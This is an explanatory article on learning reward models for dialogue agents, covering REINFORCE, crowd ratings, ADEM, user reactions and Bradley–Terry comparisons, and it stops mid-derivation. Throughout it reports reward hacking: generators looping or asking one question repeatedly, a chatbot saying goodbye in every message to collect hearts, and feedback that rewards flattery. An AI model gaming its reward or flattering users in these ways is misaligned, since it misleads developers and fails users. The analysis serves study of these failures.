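# Learning reward functions for dialogue agents from human ratings and from adversarial discriminators

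## Why conversational agents need a learned reward

A conversational agent, or dialogue agent, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, such as a chatbot, voice assistant or general-purpose AI assistant. Most current agents run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers usually train such a model in stages. It first learns to predict text from very large collections of web pages, and then to imitate example replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score is called the reward.

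For some requests, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer to a sum or running code against tests. Such checks can't determine whether a reply consoled someone or gave sound career advice, so developers have to learn the reward from data. They can learn it from people's ratings of replies or from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell human-written replies from machine-written ones.

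### Writing and imitating replies

The model that writes the agent's replies is the generator (reinforcement learning calls it the policy). It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the conversation so far, the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the generator computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The cycle stops when the software picks a special end marker. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

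$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. The reply also depends on how the software chooses it. The software can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, called sampling, or search for the most likely reply.

A language model trained only on web text continues a prompt rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with no later training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

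Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect conversations with good replies and adjust the generator's parameters to make each token of those replies more probable, given the tokens before it. The prediction task is the same as before, but the data are different and the training loss excludes the user's words, so the generator learns to write replies and not questions.

A generator trained to predict example replies learns the format of an answer and what the writers of the examples tended to say next, but it gets no information about which of two replies is better. It is penalized only slightly if it predicts every word of an example except a crucial "not", and it gets no credit if it would have written something better than the example.

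### Why the early systems were dull

In the mid-2010s researchers trained generators by imitation alone, often on film subtitles or tweets. The replies were grammatical but very boring. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a generator trained on 20 million pairs of lines from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. Its top reply to "what is your name" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91, or a probability of roughly 0.40 per token. "My name is Robert" had an average of −1.55, or roughly 0.21 per token.

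The phrase "I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for a single phrase, and it fits after almost any question. When a question asks for a name, the probability of a specific answer is divided among Robert, John and every other name, while the probability of "I don't know" stays on one reply. So even a generator that had learned perfectly how film characters talk could produce "I don't know" when the software searched for its most likely reply.

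There are other explanations. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, reviewed three: too little built-in variability, the wrong training objective, and too weak a link between the user's message and the reply. They added a fourth, over-confidence. In training, the generator predicts each token from the correct preceding words, but in use it must rely on its own. When generating replies, they always chose the most likely token. They found that the probability of that token grew step by step, until one model began to repeat itself, which they call a snowball effect. Their plots cover a single user message, so this explanation is plausible but still only a conjecture.

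Li and Galley's team tackled the problem without reinforcement learning by ranking candidate replies on how specific they were to the message, marking down those that were probable whatever the user had said. On Twitter data, the number of distinct word pairs divided by the number of words generated rose from 0.107 to 0.270. But the method could only reorder replies that the old generator had produced. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) note in their survey, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, that such lists tend to be bland throughout, so reordering eased the problem without removing it.

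The remedy also didn't stop conversations from going in circles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a generator with this remedy talk to each other. Within three turns, they were repeating "See you later" endlessly. Each line is a reasonable answer to the one before it, so training that looks at one reply at a time cannot detect that the conversation is stuck.

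Today's generators are far larger, learn from better examples and seldom answer everything with "I don't know", but imitation still has the same limits. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning updates the generator per token, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the whole reply and also shows the generator what to avoid.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains the generator with a numerical score instead of an example reply. At each training step, the generator samples a reply to a prompt, a reward function scores it, and an update changes the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A robot or game-playing program collects rewards over a sequence of moves, while the standard setup for language models is simpler. The whole reply counts as one action with one reward, and the next prompt comes from a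 dataset.

The update is called a policy gradient. In its basic form, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\;\approx\;\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The symbols $x$, $y$, $y_t$ and $T$ have the same meanings as above. The generator's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the generator with those parameters assigns to a token. $J(\theta)$ is the generator's average reward, which training is meant to increase. $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases the expression after it fastest. The reward for this reply is $r(x,y)$, and the baseline $b(x)$ estimates the reward that the generator usually receives in this context.

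If the baseline is 0.5, a reply that scores 0.8 has a weight of +0.3, and the update raises the probability of every token in it. A reply that scores 0.1 has a weight of −0.4, so the update lowers the probability of its tokens. Without the baseline, the update would raise the probability of both replies, the first more than the second, and the generator would need many more samples to learn to favor the better one.

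The reward enters the formula only as a number and doesn't need to be differentiated, so a rule, a person or another neural network can supply it. Supervised fine-tuning is also a special case of the formula. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* that giving human-written replies a fixed reward of 1 amounts to ordinary imitation training. They kept mixing these imitation steps into the reinforcement learning because training otherwise became unstable after a few hours, even though the generator had first been trained by imitation. A low reward marks a reply as bad without showing what a good one looks like, and the generator is very unlikely to find a good one by random sampling.

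### Rewards written by hand

The obvious next step was to write down what makes a good reply. In the 2016 work, Li and colleagues rewarded the generator with a weighted sum of three scores. "Ease of answering" was high when a separate model gave a low probability to eight stock phrases, such as "I have no idea", as the next turn. "Information flow" was high when a speaker's new turn differed from their previous one. "Semantic coherence" was high when the reply was predictable from the conversation and the previous turn was predictable from the reply. The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. Two copies of the generator then talked to each other for up to five turns and learned from this combined reward.

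Training with this reward improved the generator, but mainly at what the reward described. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, against 3.40 for the earlier remedy and 2.68 for plain imitation. Part of that gain is built in, because the experiment counted a conversation as over when a stock phrase appeared or a speaker repeated itself, and the reward discouraged both. Human judgments are better evidence, and judges preferred the new generator's simulated conversations 72% of the time and the earlier remedy's 12%. They also found its single replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%. On the general quality of single replies, the result was nearly even, with the new generator winning 40% of comparisons and losing 36%.

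The model also exploited gaps in the reward. The reward penalised a speaker for repeating its last turn, so some conversations settled into longer loops, with the two copies of the model repeatedly asking each other's name and age. Others wandered off the subject. Li and colleagues wrote that the fundamental problem was that a hand-written reward cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

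A later experiment shows a generator fully exploiting such a gap. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) rewarded replies that contained a question word and a question mark, because good listeners ask questions. The generator, trained with REINFORCE, learned to ask one question repeatedly. People who chatted with it gave it a total of 9.80 out of 28, the lowest among ten versions trained on five different rewards, even though their chats with it were the longest.

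That last detail matters because conversation length is itself a popular reward. Gao and colleagues list turns per session as the measure of success for casual chatbots, and describe how Microsoft optimised XiaoIce for it over the long run. In Saleh's comparison, a reward for length would have ranked the worst agent first.

Reward hacking is raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. It depends on the training method as well as the reward. Plain REINFORCE adjusted only the generator's choice of words. Saleh's team used the same reward for questions to train a version that also adjusted a summary of the whole reply, and this version scored highest, with 14.14 points.

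Mixing several hand-written rewards makes cheating harder, since a trick that raises one tends to lower another. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) tested this on an agent meant to convey information. Rewarded only for how much information it covered, the agent covered more but lost coherence, and ended up worse than the version it started from. When a reward for coherence was added, it did better than that version. But when Saleh's team used plain REINFORCE to train a generator on all five of their rewards at once, it scored 13.84, slightly below the 14.27 of the model it started from. So hand-written rewards can help only with faults that somebody has already noticed and knows how to measure.

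### Two questions to learn from

People can usually tell a good reply from a bad one without being able to state the rule. They could judge every reply themselves, but training needs far more judgments than they can provide. A learned reward is a model that picks up the pattern from a limited amount of human data and then scores as many replies as training requires.

One kind of stand-in, a ratings-based reward, estimates whether a person would approve of a reply. Developers show people replies, collect their scores, votes or comparisons, and use these to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to a reply in its context.

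The other kind estimates whether a person could have written the reply. It is learned from conversations between people, which already exist in huge quantities and don't need to be rated. A discriminator learns to tell the human replies in these conversations from the generator's, and the reward is high when it classifies a generated reply as human. Li and colleagues brought this idea to dialogue in 2017, modeling it on the Turing test. Both kinds of reward belong to broader categories. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also covers robots and games, treats learning from preferences and learning from demonstrations as two main ways to obtain a reward.

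The two questions can have different answers, and neither question is quite the one a user cares about. The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a user with eight months of lucky trades asks whether to quit a steady job and trade cryptocurrency full time.

Reply A is flattering: "That takes real courage, and your results show you have a gift for this. People who back themselves are the ones who win. Go for it!"

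Reply B is candid: "I'd keep the job for now. You can't know from eight good months in a rising market whether you could live off this. How long could you pay the rent if you lost half your savings?"

Reply C is a shrug of the sort that fills online chat: "lol idk, crypto is wild. you do you".

The user needs B. A rater who reads quickly, or who is the hopeful trader, may prefer A. A discriminator trained on casual online chat may rate C the most human of the three and mark B down for being too well composed. The hand-written rewards would be no more reliable. A and B are both coherent and easy to answer, and the rule about questions favours B only because B contains one.

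Misjudging a single reply does little harm, but training repeatedly pushes the generator towards whatever the reward overvalues. The generator may end up praising every plan or giving a noncommittal answer to every question. Learning the reward doesn't remove this risk, known as reward hacking. Gao and colleagues warned in 2018 that a learned measure, with its thousands or millions of parameters, is arguably easier to fool than a simple formula, and that this can happen without the developer noticing.

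The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the generator as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The stronger the penalty, the closer the generator stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave the penalty out. How well it protects also depends on how the generator behaves at the start. Making reply A common will incur a large penalty if the fine-tuned generator almost never flatters, but the penalty will do little to stop a generator that already flatters half its users from flattering the rest.

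## Learning a reward from the scores people give

A reward learned from human ratings can't be much better than those ratings, so its quality depends heavily on whom developers ask, what they show the raters, when they ask and what kind of answer they accept.

### Choosing the raters and the question

Users are the obvious people to ask for ratings, because the agent is built for them and they know what they wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that paid annotators who follow written guidelines express the researchers' preferences rather than the users'. But most users never rate anything, and those who do may rate in a hurry or a bad mood.

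Developers can choose which replies annotators rate, and can have several annotators rate the same one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made annotators' judgements the main reward because users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Annotators' weakness is that they are reading a stranger's conversation. In the lucky trader's case that distance could help, since an annotator with no savings at stake is better placed to prefer the candid reply B.

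Raters can score a single reply or a whole conversation. A score for a single reply shows exactly which words it applies to, but some faults only appear over several turns, such as a stock phrase that is fine once but irritating the fifth time. A score for the whole conversation reflects these faults, but doesn't show which turn raised or lowered it.

The timing of a rating also matters, because the trader knows right after reading reply A that it was pleasant but learns only months later whether the advice was good. Han and colleagues list signals ranging from an instant thumbs-up to whether the user comes back the next day, and they warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

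A yes-or-no rating suits a question with a factual answer, such as whether the user got the phone number they wanted. A scale from 1 to 5 records how good a reply was, but people use such scales differently. Developers can also ask separately about qualities such as fluency and relevance. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, tried further questions but kept only overall appropriateness, because raters either disagreed about the others or gave much the same answers as for appropriateness. People are often better at comparing two replies than at scoring one, so many developers now collect comparisons instead.

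### Two hundred thousand crowd labels

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes an instructive early attempt to learn a reward from scores. A Montreal team built the chatbot for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building a spoken agent for small talk. The team collected annotators' scores for single replies and users' scores for whole conversations, trained on each, and tested the results on live users.

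The chatbot had 22 components that proposed replies, including templates, search tools and neural networks. Fixed rules handled a few cases, such as a user asking the chatbot's name. Otherwise, a trained selector scored all the proposed replies and chose one. The learned reward could therefore change which reply the user heard but not its wording.

For the first reward, paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read the last few lines of a real conversation with four candidate replies, and rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. The team collected 199,678 of these ratings. It didn't ask workers to rate fluency, because most components retrieved sentences that were already fluent. It also didn't ask about relevance to the topic, because raters seldom agree on it.

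The team read through the labels and found that workers often overrated generic replies. "Can you elaborate on that?" is a decent answer to almost anything, so a worker who sees it once has no reason to mark it down. The team therefore changed every 5 to a 4 for four components that mostly produced stock phrases. They also took a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words such as "and" or "it", and capped the scores of a film component that had a bug.

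These corrections were sensible, but they made the learned reward partly hand-written. The scorer's inputs included which component had produced the reply, so it could learn part of the correction without learning anything about generic replies. The team appears to have corrected the labels before setting some aside for testing, in which case the test results also partly measured how well the scorer predicted the corrections.

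The scorer was a small neural network with 1,458 inputs describing the conversation and the reply. It gave a probability to each of the five labels, and the reward was the average label under those probabilities:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,P(k\mid x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the candidate reply and $P(k\mid x,y)$ is the predicted probability that a worker would label it $k$. A reply that is certain to get a 3 and a reply that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5 both have a score of 3, although a user would probably notice the difference.

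On 38,831 test labels, the scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The scorer's mean squared error was 1.10, compared with 1.30 for always guessing the average label, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation. About 8% of the replies it chose were ones that workers had labeled excellent, more than twice the share for picking at random or for two simple rules. But 46% were poor or very poor, partly because the components had often proposed nothing better.

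### Spreading one score over many turns

The team doubted whether workers' labels reflected what users wanted, so they built a second reward model from users' own scores. At the end of a conversation, Alexa asked the user for a score from 1 to 5. The team had 4,340 conversations with scores, and used 3,255 of them to fit a linear regression with 23 features. The features included the first scorer's label probabilities, the length of the reply, the mood of the user's last message, signs of confusion such as a short "what?", and the number of turns so far. The fit minimised

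$$\sum_{d}\sum_{t}\big(g(h_{d,t},a_{d,t})-R_d\big)^2$$

where $R_d$ is the user's score for conversation $d$, $h_{d,t}$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $a_{d,t}$ is the agent's reply at that turn and $g$ is the reward model's prediction.

The target $R_d$ does not depend on the turn $t$, so every reply in a conversation has the same target. Suppose an agent gives a user excellent advice at turn 3 and misunderstands a question at turn 9, and the user gives the conversation a 2. The target for both replies is then 2. With enough conversations, the regression should learn to score good replies higher, since they appear more often in well-rated conversations, but a few thousand conversations are not enough.

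On the 1,085 test conversations, the mean squared error was 0.96, 3% lower than the 0.99 from always guessing the average score. The rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions order conversations by score, was 0.19. Serban and colleagues blame the weak predictions on the small dataset and the many things besides the replies that affect a user's score. A single misunderstanding at the end can ruin the score of an otherwise excellent conversation. Alexa often misheard people, some users were children, and others had wanted to play a game.

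The credit assignment problem is working out which of many actions led to a delayed reward. The team also tried a cruder solution, in which they skipped the regression and trained the selector on users' scores with a version of REINFORCE. They divided each score equally among the turns, then set a turn's share to zero if the user's next message was negative. In a 20-turn conversation with a score of 4, each reply received 0.2, or zero if a negative message followed it.

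This method penalizes the last reply before the outburst, even if the user had been getting annoyed for some time. It also subtracted no baseline, so training made all the other replies more likely, even in a conversation with a score of 1.

Choosing between the two kinds of score means trading off bias against variance. The crowd labels were plentiful and each applied to a single reply, so a reward fitted to them was stable, but it measured the approval of workers who weren't in the conversation. The users' scores measured what the reward was meant to capture, but they were so few and erratic that they could easily mislead the training.

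The team's last method kept the crowd labels but tried to train the selector to consider how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation. Training took place in a simulation built from recorded conversations. The first scorer rated each reply from −2 for very poor to +2 for excellent. Another model then predicted what sort of message the user would send next, such as a question or an angry statement, and the simulation continued from a real conversation that had reached a similar point. The selector was trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each choice, so it could learn that a dull but safe reply brings little reward later.

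In the first live test, in the summer of 2017, Alexa randomly assigned each user to one of six selectors. About 200 users rated each selector.

| How the selector chose replies | Reward used in training | Average user score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: a factual answer if there was one, otherwise a template | None | 2.86 |
| Highest predicted crowd label | Crowd labels | 2.80 |
| Highest predicted user score | Regression on user scores | 2.74 |
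| REINFORCE | User scores divided among turns | 2.86 |
| REINFORCE | Regression on user scores | 2.84 |
| Q-learning in simulation | Crowd labels | 3.15 |

The margin of error on each average was about 0.2, so the first five were indistinguishable. Neither selector trained with the regression did better than a fixed rule. The winner hadn't used the users' scores, and its average of 3.15 was above the 2.92 average for all semi-final teams.

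The winning selector, which combined crowd labels with foresight, did not keep its lead when the team twice reran it against the selector that had learned from the divided scores. It lost the first rerun by 2.92 to 3.06 and won the second by 3.06 to 3.03, and neither gap was statistically significant. Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience had changed, with fewer children as the school holidays ended and more users who had already tried rival chatbots. That may be so, but the highest of six noisy averages also tends to be high partly by chance.

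### Users who leave without a score

All these averages leave out the users who stopped the chatbot before giving a score. Serban and colleagues ignored those conversations when fitting the regression and in the live tests, and acknowledge that this biased both. They think the missing users had probably found the chatbot very poor, or had expected it to do something else.

An average score can be misleading when dissatisfied users are less likely to leave one. Suppose that 50 of 100 users would give an agent a 4 and the other 50 a 2, for a true average of 3.0. If 40 of the satisfied users leave a score but only 10 of the dissatisfied ones do, the average rises to 3.6. If the developers then make the agent so irritating that those 10 also leave without giving a score, the average rises to 4.0.

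A reward model fitted to these scores has the same problem. The worst replies make people leave, so they mostly occur in conversations without a score, and the model is trained on too few of them to learn how bad they are. More scores of the same kind won't help. The team suggested having outside annotators rate every conversation, which would fill the gaps but replace the users' opinions with the annotators'. They did remove a related bias by discarding the scores of returning users, who may have come back because they liked the chatbot the first time.

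### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

People might be more willing to rate an agent that asked them less often. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a telephone agent that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. It asked callers whether they had found all the information they were looking for, but only when it could not predict the answer. The agent gained 20 points for a success and lost one point for each turn, so a successful six-turn call scored 14 and a failed one scored −6.

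The reward model was a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of a new conversation from the outcomes of similar ones and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. To measure similarity, the researchers first had a neural network compress each conversation into 64 numbers. The predicted probability of success was

$$P(\text{success})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

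where $\mu$ is the model's best estimate, with positive values pointing to success, $\sigma^2$ is its uncertainty and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. After an initial period of asking more often, the agent asked for a rating only if this probability lay between 0.15 and 0.85. With $\mu=1.5$ and almost no uncertainty, the probability is 0.93, so the agent trusts the prediction and trains on it. If $\sigma^2$ is 3 because the model has seen few conversations like this one, the same estimate gives 0.77 and the agent asks. The model also had a term for noise, so that one careless rating could not pull its predictions too far.

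The callers were paid volunteers with set tasks, and they often reported success even though they had forgotten to ask for something on their list, such as the address. An older safeguard against these mistaken ratings was to keep only the calls where the caller's rating matched an automatic check of the task. This discarded about 200 of every 700 calls, and it works only if the researchers know what the caller was supposed to find out.

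The agent that used a Gaussian process needed about 150 ratings in 850 calls, while an agent trained directly on callers' ratings needed one for every call. Between calls 400 and 500, callers rated about 91% of each agent's calls as successful. From call 500 to call 850, the rate was 90.9% for the Gaussian process agent and 87.1% for the other. Using fewer ratings with a noise model thus worked better than using all the ratings and treating them as correct.

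The predictions were biased towards success. In the calls where the agent didn't ask for a rating, the model recognised practically all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures, so the agent received the full reward for nearly a hundred failed calls. That did little damage when nine in ten calls succeeded, but it would be more serious for an agent that failed often. The reduction in rating requests also relied on 8,565 earlier calls to the same service, which the researchers used without ratings to train the compression network. Whether a caller found the information is also far easier to predict than whether somebody enjoyed a chat.

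### ADEM and the reversed sentences

For open-ended chat, Lowe and colleagues tried to predict ratings of single replies. Their model, ADEM (short for automatic dialogue evaluation model), was meant for comparing chatbots without paying for new ratings each time, but a scorer like this is also an obvious candidate for a reward. They collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations. The replies came from two systems that retrieved existing text, one that generated new text, and people. ADEM scored a reply with the formula

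$$\text{score}=\frac{c^{\top}M\hat r+r^{\top}N\hat r-\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $c$, $r$ and $\hat r$ are lists of 50 numbers that represent the conversation, a reference reply by a person, and the reply under test. Training adjusted the matrices $M$ and $N$, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the result on roughly the same scale as the ratings. A reply scored well if its numbers matched those of the conversation and the reference reply.

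ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the ratings of individual replies. For BLEU, a popular measure that counts words shared with the reference reply, the correlation was 0.12 at best. When the researchers averaged the scores for each of the four sources of replies, ADEM's correlation was 0.95, but this figure comes from only four data points. It is also the wrong test for a reward, because reinforcement learning compares the replies of one generator with each other. A reward therefore has to rank replies from a single source, including one absent from its training data.

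Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on replies from three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth. Its correlation with human scores fell to 0.13 on average, and to 0.03 for one of the retrieval systems. Some of the drop is expected, because replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from four. It is still a bad sign for using ADEM as a reward, because training keeps changing the generator into a system that ADEM wasn't trained on. ADEM also needs a reference reply, which doesn't exist in a live conversation. A version that used only the conversation reached a correlation of 0.36 on replies from all four sources.

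Two years later, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested the model by altering its input. ADEM gave an average score of 2.75 to Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. Reversing the word order left the average at 2.75, and jumbling the words or keeping only the nouns lowered it only to 2.73. Repeating the user's own words back raised it to 3.03. The reply "fantastic! how are you?", used in every conversation, averaged 3.18 and scored higher than the real reply 87% of the time.

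They also searched a large collection of tweets for the ones that ADEM scored highest as replies in a given conversation. When the search covered the whole collection, ADEM gave the top-scoring tweets an average of 3.93. Annotators who rated 250 of ADEM's top-scoring replies gave them 1.9 on average. One of these replies told someone getting over a cold where to buy an autographed copy of something. Training a generator against a reward is roughly the same as this search, except that the generator can also compose new sentences.

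Sai and colleagues attribute ADEM's narrow range of scores to its formula, which they argue pushes the numbers representing different replies close together. But Lowe and colleagues fixed the network that produced those numbers before fitting ADEM to the ratings, so the fitting can't have moved them. Lowe and colleagues' own explanation seems better: they fitted ADEM by minimising squared error, which penalises large errors heavily, so a model whose predictions are often uncertain learns to give scores near the average. The scores of a well-fitted model with a correlation of 0.44 should spread only 0.44 times as widely as the ratings.

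The narrow range of scores is fairly harmless in a reward, because training subtracts a baseline and developers can rescale the result. Ranking responses in the wrong order is more serious, because a generator trained on ADEM's scores would soon learn to produce "fantastic! how are you?".

Lowe and colleagues had anticipated a milder form of this problem. Raters like generic replies because they fit so many conversations, so a model that predicts ratings will score them highly too. Serban's team had found the same preference in their crowdsourced labels and corrected it by hand.

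### Hearts, thumbs and complaints

Companies with millions of users can now collect far more than a few thousand scores. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's AI chatbot can leave on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and counted every message without one as a negative example. This gives every message a rating, but it treats a missing heart as disapproval, when most users who left none were presumably content.

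They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The reward model's average score also predicted how the rate of hearts would change with a new version of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. As with ADEM, this shows that the model could rank whole systems, and none of the ten had been trained to raise its score.

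When the team trained the chatbot on hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, the heaviest weighting they tried raised the rate of hearts by 28% but lowered the score from the helpfulness reward by 16%. The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. People tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. With a third of that weight on hearts, the rate rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by 4%, and the team saw no repeated goodbyes.

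Nie and colleagues found similar faults in reward models that predicted a thumbs-up or whether the user would keep chatting. Users rarely give a clarifying question a thumbs-up but do give one to the full answer that follows, so the thumbs-up model scored long-winded answers higher than questions. Thumbs ratings also cluster at the end of a chat, where people exchange compliments, which encourages sycophancy. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so the model could predict reactions well from the kind of conversation while ignoring the reply. The model also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

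Users also give feedback in words, such as "that's wrong" or "great job", but how often they do so depends on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from such messages. In its preliminary analysis of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 82% of the follow-up messages contain no explicit feedback and 17% are negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand, some of them from WildChat, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback, although a follow-up question is not always a complaint.

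Even clear praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a chatbot for complying when it should have refused. *WildReward* found that users also complained about correct refusals. Han and colleagues found that their heart model gave valid refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data barely helped. Refusals made up less than 3% of both the praised replies and the replies that drew complaints in Liu and colleagues' sample, so they can't explain most of the noise. Training on the content of complaints, not just their presence, helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

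More data averages out some kinds of noise and not others. *CleanRM* (2026) sets out the reason for a reward model fitted to likes or clicks. If the recorded label of an example is wrong with probability $\rho$, the expected training loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\hat r,r^*)+\rho\,\ell(\hat r,1-r^*)$$

where $r^*$ is the true label, 0 or 1, $\hat r$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The first term pulls the prediction towards the truth and the second pulls it away. If users mislabel every kind of reply 20% of the time, the model learns to give good replies 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The scores are less extreme than they should be, but the order is right.

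Thumbs become misleading when $\rho$ differs between kinds of reply. Suppose a useful clarifying question gets a thumbs-up 10% of the time and an empty goodbye 30% of the time. The model will learn to score the goodbye higher, and more data will only reinforce this error, which nobody can detect from the thumbs alone. *CleanRM* collects a small number of trustworthy labels and uses them to calibrate the rest, so somebody still has to rate replies carefully.

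After an experiment with the twelfth version of their model failed, Nie and colleagues stopped using the predicted thumbs-up as a reward in reinforcement learning. They now use the prediction only to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples for the next round of training, and the reward comes from annotators.

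## Learning a reward from comparisons between replies

When raters pick the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, a habit of scoring high or low no longer affects the data. These habits differ a lot between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studies aesthetic judgements rather than dialogue, one annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them, but they still differed in how often they called a tie. Some never did, while one did in a quarter of cases.

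The method now in use comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. They fitted a reward model to the choices, trained the agent on it, and sent clips of the agent's new behaviour back for comparison. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as with the true reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to train one robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. The researchers used comparisons rather than scores mainly because comparisons were more consistent. In a test with simulated feedback, comparisons also worked much better than scores for fitting the reward on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the games.

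Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this to a general-purpose assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

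The basic method has changed little since. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise comparisons remain common, and most reward models learn from them through the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer. It reads the conversation and the reply, then outputs a single number at the last token instead of predicting the next word.

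### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. For two replies $y$ and $y'$ in the same context $x$, with rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ is

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

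Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody observes the scores, only the choices, so training looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

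Here $y^+$ is the reply the rater chose, $y^-$ is the other reply, and $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters. The slope of each term with respect to the score gap is $-(1-\sigma)$, and its size is the probability the model assigned to the reply the rater didn't choose. A comparison therefore has little effect on the scores if the model assigned the rater's choice a probability of 95%, and the slope is 19 times as large if it assigned that choice 5%.

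Suppose 100 raters compare the lucky trader's flattering reply A with the candid reply B, and 60 choose A. If the score gap is $d$, the loss is

$$-60\log\sigma(d)-40\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

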